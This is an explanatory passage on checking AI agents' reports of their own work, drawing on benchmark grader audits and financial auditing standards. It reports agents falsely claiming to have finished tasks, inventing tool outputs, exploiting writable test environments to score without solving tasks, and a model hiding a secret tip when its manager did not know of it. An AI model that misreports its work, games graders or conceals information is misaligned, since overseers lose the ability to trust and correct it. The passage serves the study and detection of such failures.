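Some state-based graders check that the requested change was made but not whether the agent changed anything else. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own graders, which still pass an agent that also creates a second record. When the researchers looked through the logs of tasks that asked only for information, they found unrequested changes in 9 of 465 for one type of agent and 2 of 466 for another.

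### Audits of the graders

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the official graders of six benchmarks. They gave the graders solutions whose correctness they had established separately, such as a reference solution with one step removed, and counted only defects that appeared when they ran the real grader.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept a nearly correct solution; in 24 more, the database check accepts an agent that does nothing |
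| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 106 | 36 give full marks to a solution with a piece missing |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use, graded by an AI judge) | 500 | 72 get a different verdict on identical input |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

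The correct response to the 24 tasks in tau2-bench changes nothing in the database, for example because the agent should refuse a request. Checking the final state therefore cannot show whether the agent handled the customer properly or never replied.

One grader in Agents' Last Exam checked five totals but not which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to a solution that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". A manager who compared only the refund totals would make the same kind of mistake.

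Write access has caused failures in benchmarks too. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known programming and command-line benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official graders ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its code could modify, then accepted the output. NIST, the US standards institute, had collected similar cases in late 2025. In one, agents searched a project's history for information about its future state, so agents shouldn't be able to read the expected answers either.

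A grader can also trust a tool that doesn't do what it reports. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) examines MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to add to a record, the benchmark replies that the request "executed successfully" but changes nothing. The grader then takes that message as evidence that the record changed. The benchmark's designers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but not to the agent. The published success rates for these tasks, up to 71%, therefore measure whether agents sent the right request, not whether any record changed.

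The same audit found that a car-rental tool in another benchmark, AgentDojo, left the end time out of the stored booking but included it in the confirmation message. A platform log would preserve that misleading message, so the checker has to read the stored booking.

Graders also mark good work as failed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong. In most of these the agent had done the task, and in the rest the task was broken. They found no wrong verdicts among the 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in a business database, though with so few runs the true error rate could be as high as about 12%. OSWorld also checks the final state, yet 17.5% of its verdicts were wrong, mostly because its graders missed valid alternative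 solutions. The reviewers looked only at recorded failures, so they could not measure how often these benchmarks pass bad work.

A state-based grader is only as good as the conditions it checks. The defects are a reason to test a grader with known right and wrong answers before relying on it. Going back to the agent's report would have missed the same faults and many others.

### What the records leave open

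A record can show that an action happened without showing that it was right. All 37 matching refunds could have gone to customers who had already returned the kettle and been refunded. The agent may also have skipped a required step, such as asking the customer to confirm. A study by Cao and colleagues, cited in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of the runs that an earlier version of tau2-bench had counted as successes. To catch these problems, the checker has to read the database and also compare the platform log with the company's rules.

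Agents often need write access to the records used to check them. An agent that manages support tickets can mark one as solved without solving anything, whereas an agent can't create a false refund in the processor's ledger without moving money. The ticket's status is evidence supplied by the agent, so the manager has to check something else, such as whether the customer wrote again. Standards for such cases are still at an early stage. NIST (2026) asked in a February concept paper how organisations should identify, authorise and audit AI agents.

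Research and judgement tasks may have no system of record. For example, no ledger shows whether a market analysis is sound. Sometimes a partial record exists, such as the list of opened files that Smyth and colleagues used, but the agent may not have understood a file it opened. The log of an analysis can also mislead. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts read 32 reports by agents that had gone ahead with an analysis when they should have stopped. Judged by the log alone, all 32 would have failed, but 15 of the reports left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. The other 17 drew forbidden conclusions or recommended actions that had been ruled out.

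An AI judge can be useful when it examines the finished work and someone has measured how often the judge is wrong. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested a judge of financial spreadsheets on 218 examples, half of which contained a planted error. The judge gave the right verdict 98.2% of the time and missed 3.4% of the errors. However, the planted errors were unambiguous and the judge was told which criterion to check, so it would probably do worse on a mistake that nobody had listed.

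Checking also takes time. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, contributors examined one model's failed runs, and other reviewers then checked the contributors' explanations. This process required expertise as well as time, and it found that 9 of 168 runs had been unfairly marked wrong. Having an AI agent write the checks is faster but not yet reliable. On Terminal-Bench, the automatically generated graders of Zhang and colleagues accepted only 45% of the correct reference solutions, so a user would lose much of the time saved to investigating false alarms.

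In the refund example, a script can compare the two lists in seconds, but a person has to investigate the six differences. At 15 minutes each, that takes an hour and a half. If issuing a refund by hand takes three minutes, the manager could have done all 40 in two hours, so the agent saved only half an hour. It would save more time to have ordinary software block any refund that doesn't match an approved order, amount and account, and allow only one refund per order. That would have stopped the two misdirected refunds and the three extra ones, and the manager would only have had to look for missing refunds.

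## Does the lesson hold when an agent errs rather than deceives?

A manager who checks an agent's refunds against the payment processor's ledger is using a method that auditors developed to detect fraud. At Satyam and Peregrine, someone knew which documents the auditors would ask for and forged them. An agent that misreads an error page isn't trying to deceive anyone, so the fraud cases may be a poor guide to checking it.

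An honest clerk's records are useful evidence because the clerk's mistakes tend to show up in them, whereas a competent forger would leave fewer traces. A clerk who forgets to post a cheque, for example, has no proof of posting. Similarly, if a payment processor rejects a refund, the rejection normally appears in the agent's log, even if the agent overlooks it in its report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* offers some support for this. Given transcripts of one false success and one real one, from customer-service tasks it had not seen, a simple classifier that weighed the words in them picked out the false one 83% of the time.

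Deliberate hiding also seems rare, judging by Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. If most failures are honest mistakes, reading the agent's own log would catch most of them. A manager who instead checks every claim against an outside record would spend hours guarding against forgery that hardly ever happens.

### What the agent's own log is worth

Illustrative figures for the hypothetical auditor from the McKesson example can quantify this objection. Suppose again that 90% of claims are true and that 98% of the true ones come with matching evidence. The result then depends on how often false claims also come with matching evidence.

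| Evidence | False claims that come with matching evidence | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| A forger's documents | 95% | 9.7% |
| An erring agent's own log | 30% | 3.3% |
| An independent record | 2% | 0.2% |

The erring agent's log removes two-thirds of the original 10% risk, whereas the forger's documents barely reduce it. Of 1,000 claims the manager accepts because of the log, 33 are false. Checking them all against the independent record would catch about 32 of the false claims and raise about 19 false alarms. This checking is worth doing if the claims are about patients' medication, but it may be too much work if they are about thank-you emails.

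So the objection holds for a log like this one. But the 30% is only an assumption, and the true figure is much higher for some kinds of evidence.

### How auditing standards separate error from fraud

Under both the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) and the PCAOB's *AS 2401*, a misstatement is fraud if someone caused it intentionally, and error otherwise. An employee who records a January sale as a December one has made an error if it was an accident, but has committed fraud if it was done to meet a sales target, even though the accounts are wrong by the same amount.

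The IAASB considers fraud harder to detect than error because people conceal it. They forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor. When several people collude, false evidence can look persuasive. Managers are a greater risk than other employees because they can often override the controls meant to stop fraud. In the British text, the FRC states only that the risk of missing fraud "may be higher". That seems the safer generalisation, since a clumsy forgery can be easier to find than a subtle mistake.

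Both standard-setters warn that procedures that work against error may fail against fraud, as bank reconciliations did at Satyam. A procedure that exposes fraud, such as getting a letter directly from the bank, usually exposes errors too, so an auditor who prepares for fraud and finds only errors has mostly lost time.

Auditors also have to choose procedures before they know whether a misstatement comes from error or fraud. The PCAOB notes that intent is difficult to determine, and that a missing contract may be hidden or misfiled. It tells auditors to assume neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest. The IAASB adds that error and fraud are hard to tell apart in matters of judgement, such as accounting estimates.

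The refund manager has the same difficulty. The log shows "success", the ledger shows nothing, and either a misreading or an invention could explain the difference. Suppose one in five false claims comes from an agent that invents its evidence, and that the log matches these claims 95% of the time. The rest are mistakes, which the log matches 30% of the time. By checking the log, the manager would catch most of the mistakes but few of the inventions, so inventions would make up 44% of the false claims the manager accepts. A survey of all agent failures can therefore understate how much invented evidence matters to someone who relies on logs.

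Intent matters more once the auditor has found a problem. The IAASB treats even a small fraud by a senior manager as significant, because it casts doubt on that manager's integrity. For the same reason, someone who finds that an agent invented one log entry should trust its other entries less.

### When the report and the evidence share a mistake

An agent that makes an honest mistake can also produce evidence that matches it, if the agent relies on the same false belief when it does the work and when it gathers the evidence. The clearest examples are in programming, because coding agents often write both a program and the tests for it.

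Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, describe a Java method that compares two pieces of text. It should treat two copies of "abc" as equal even if the program stores them in different kinds of object, but a faulty version reported them as unequal. A model that read the faulty code wrote a test requiring the answer "unequal", so the faulty version would pass and a correct one would fail.

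The researchers tried 11 models on 318 methods from real Java projects. When given faulty code instead of the repaired version, the models wrote more tests that treated the fault as correct behavior and fewer that caught it. Results improved when the researchers replaced the code with a description of what it was meant to do, even though a model had derived that description from the faulty code. Adding the description without removing the code did not help much, because the model was still reading the fault.

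In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked five models to write programs, kept the faulty programs, and had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code existed.

If tests catch 14% of faulty programs, the other 86% pass. If 86% replaced the 30% in the illustrative table, 8.9% of accepted programs would be faulty, much closer to the forger's 9.7% than to the erring agent's 3.3%. The figure should be lower for ordinary bugs, because the researchers left out programs that crashed and chose the faults that were hardest to expose. Tests written in advance also missed three-quarters of these faults, so hiding the code from the tester only partly solves the problem.

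*Coding Triangle* (2025) reports that a model's programs scored better on tests the model wrote itself than on the official ones. The gap was up to 5% when the model chose the test inputs but a correct program supplied the answers, and up to 40% when the model supplied the answers too. The model's main weakness was therefore in knowing the right answers, and those are what a checker most needs to get from another source. The programs still failed some of the model's own tests, so those tests had some value.

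Asking other AI models for a second opinion helps less than the number of opinions suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

With the same correlation, even a panel of a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than five independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. At McKesson, the invoices and statements agreed because the same people had forged them, but AI judges can agree on a wrong answer just because their developers trained them in similar ways.

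### Convincing evidence without a plan to deceive

Training can also make false evidence common without anyone, human or model, planning a fraud, because graders may reward reports that merely look convincing.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with two small Qwen models. The researchers rewarded the models only for how far they shifted a listener's belief. As the models became more persuasive, they made up more claims. After 100 training steps, the rate at which they used false information was 0.73 with a neutral listener and nearly 1.0 with a stubborn one. If this carries over to agents' reports, a stricter grader who still reads only the report could encourage more fabrication.

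Not every reward has this effect. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training starts, whether a reward will teach a model to bluff, along with a training schedule that avoids it. The tests used small models on a synthetic task, a code task and school mathematics, and the approach may not work for large agents doing open-ended jobs.

Smyth and colleagues point out that developers often give one score to an entire run. If an agent does nine steps well, skips the tenth and reports doing all ten, a high score reinforces the false report along with the good work. In their own results, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Simple miscounting is therefore unlikely to explain most of these false claims, because an agent that had lost track of a few files should make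 them mainly after reading nearly everything.

These agents may not have meant to mislead anyone, but a report they would write whether or not they did the work is no better evidence than a forged bank statement.

### Is "deception" the right word?

Researchers disagree about what to call this behaviour. Whether it is deception or a bad habit matters to a checker, because a deceiver might adapt to a new check, while an agent with a bad habit would carry on as before.

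*DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent misrepresents the situation in pursuit of its objectives. One of its examples is an agent that reports a successful download after a tool has told it that the file doesn't exist. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses the same word for several cases:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of its query quota during a Gmail clean-up and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.
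- GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool outputs and return numbers for an Amazon return, although the real requests had produced errors.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped removing items in a Spotify task after a notice threatened its future eligibility, then marked the task complete and mentioned only the items it had added.

The agent in the Spotify case seems the most likely to have had a motive, because it changed its behavior after a threat. But it could also have obeyed the notice and then written a poor summary.

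Other researchers use the word "deception" without requiring intent. *AI Deception* (2025) defines it by its effects, as a signal that systematically gives others false beliefs and changes their actions to the sender's advantage. Anyone can test for this without knowing the model's intent, but an honest misreading could also qualify if it happened to earn the agent a reward. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts a similar complaint from philosophers, that the traditional definition, "to cause to believe what is false", includes accidents.

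Part of the dispute is only about labels. Guo and colleagues use the term "upward deception" but add that they don't mean a maliciously learned policy. *MCAIR* uses almost the same definition but calls the behavior "completion unfaithfulness" because "deception" is ambiguous. In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues call it hallucination when an agent wrongly assumes a click worked.

There is also disagreement about evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) argues that an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while itself believing the truth, and advises caution where experiments can't establish this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) sets a similar standard. An opossum that plays dead is reacting by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. A dog that whines at the door to be let out to play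 could be reacting by instinct or acting on what its owner will believe. To find out, an experimenter can change what the owner believes and see whether the dog behaves differently.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports a test of this kind on two open models. Each played a trading system that had used a secret tip and had to tell its manager whether it had received non-public information. Gemma 4's preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager didn't already know about it than when she did, and Qwen 3.6's was 13 points higher. The difference depended heavily on how the question was worded. For Gemma it was 59 points with positive wording and 8 with negative wording, and for Qwen it was 25 points and 1.

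The models' behavior therefore depended on whether a lie could work, which a fixed habit wouldn't explain. Shkolnikov doesn't conclude that they had a deceptive goal of their own, because the goal could have come from the prompt or the training data. The test was also a role-play, and Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is really trying to deceive anyone.

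On this evidence, some models can adjust a false answer to what the listener knows, but it is unclear how often they do so in everyday work. Researchers could give agents the same job twice, telling them in only one run that the user will read the ledger. If false reports were rarer in that run, the agents would be responding to the chance of being caught.

Asking the agent for its reasons won't settle the matter. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models had to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same transcript up to that point, so no particular choice could exist yet, but the models later named one as if they had made it earlier. Once a choice was in the transcript, their explanations fitted it. An agent that explains why it reported a missing refund may likewise be coming up with a reason afterwards, without meaning to mislead.

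### What a checker can do with an agent but not with a company

A developer can restore an agent's starting conditions and run the same job again, whereas an auditor can't make a company repeat its financial year. The developer should preferably rerun the job in a copy of the software, so that customers don't receive duplicate refunds. If an agent makes a random slip in 10% of runs, the chance that five independent runs all contain one is 1 in 100,000.

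Reruns are much less useful against a mistake with a lasting cause, such as an out-of-date note that the agent reads every time. The average error rate in the tests by Sheng and colleagues was 83%. If each run independently had that chance of going wrong, a majority vote of five would be wrong about 96% of the time. The agent would do better to check the current records once than to keep rereading the misleading note.

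A checker can also compare the agent's report with a protected platform log, without having to determine what the agent intended. No auditor had a comparable record of Wasendorf altering bank statements.

Developers can also inspect an open model's internal activity. *MCAIR* trains a small classifier on this activity to estimate, while the agent is still working, the risk that its report will be false. When the risk is high, the software tells the agent to review its own evidence. This reduced unfaithful reports by an average of 40.6% across three open models. The improvement suggests that many agents had the information they needed for an honest report. It doesn't show whether the false reports were oversights, because a deceptive agent might also correct its report when told to review the evidence.

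A company's fraud usually stays within that company, but thousands of customers may run the same model with the same flaw. Shared mistakes are more harmful because they don't cancel out, but they are easier to study. If a flaw affects 3% of 10,000 jobs, a full check of 100 random jobs has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected job. For a flaw that affects one job in a thousand, the chance is under 10%, so rare and serious failures need a more targeted search.

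### Which checks need an adversary

| Check | Against a forger | Against a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read a record the agent can't write to | Essential, because the agent can make its own records match | Essential if one false belief could shape both the report and the proof |
| Compare report and record in both directions | Finds hidden entries | Finds forgotten entries |
| Look up the record's address independently | Avoids an imitation website | Avoids an old address the agent still trusts |
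| Ask whether agreeing sources are independent | Reveals collusion | Reveals shared data or training |
| Keep the sample secret and check without warning | Stops the agent preparing evidence | Unnecessary if the sample is random |
| Sign receipts and lock the logs | Prevents tampering | Protects only against accidental changes |

Secret samples and signed receipts mainly make sense if the agent might work against the checker. The manager of a small shop could reasonably do without them, and could rely on the agent's log for cheap, reversible jobs where errors normally leave a trace. Companies that give agents access to their own transcripts, or train them to pass a particular check, have more reason to use these safeguards.

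The other four checks don't depend on anyone's intent. Auditors needed them because people at the company could make false evidence match false claims. An agent can do the same by mistake when it writes a program and its tests from one misunderstanding.
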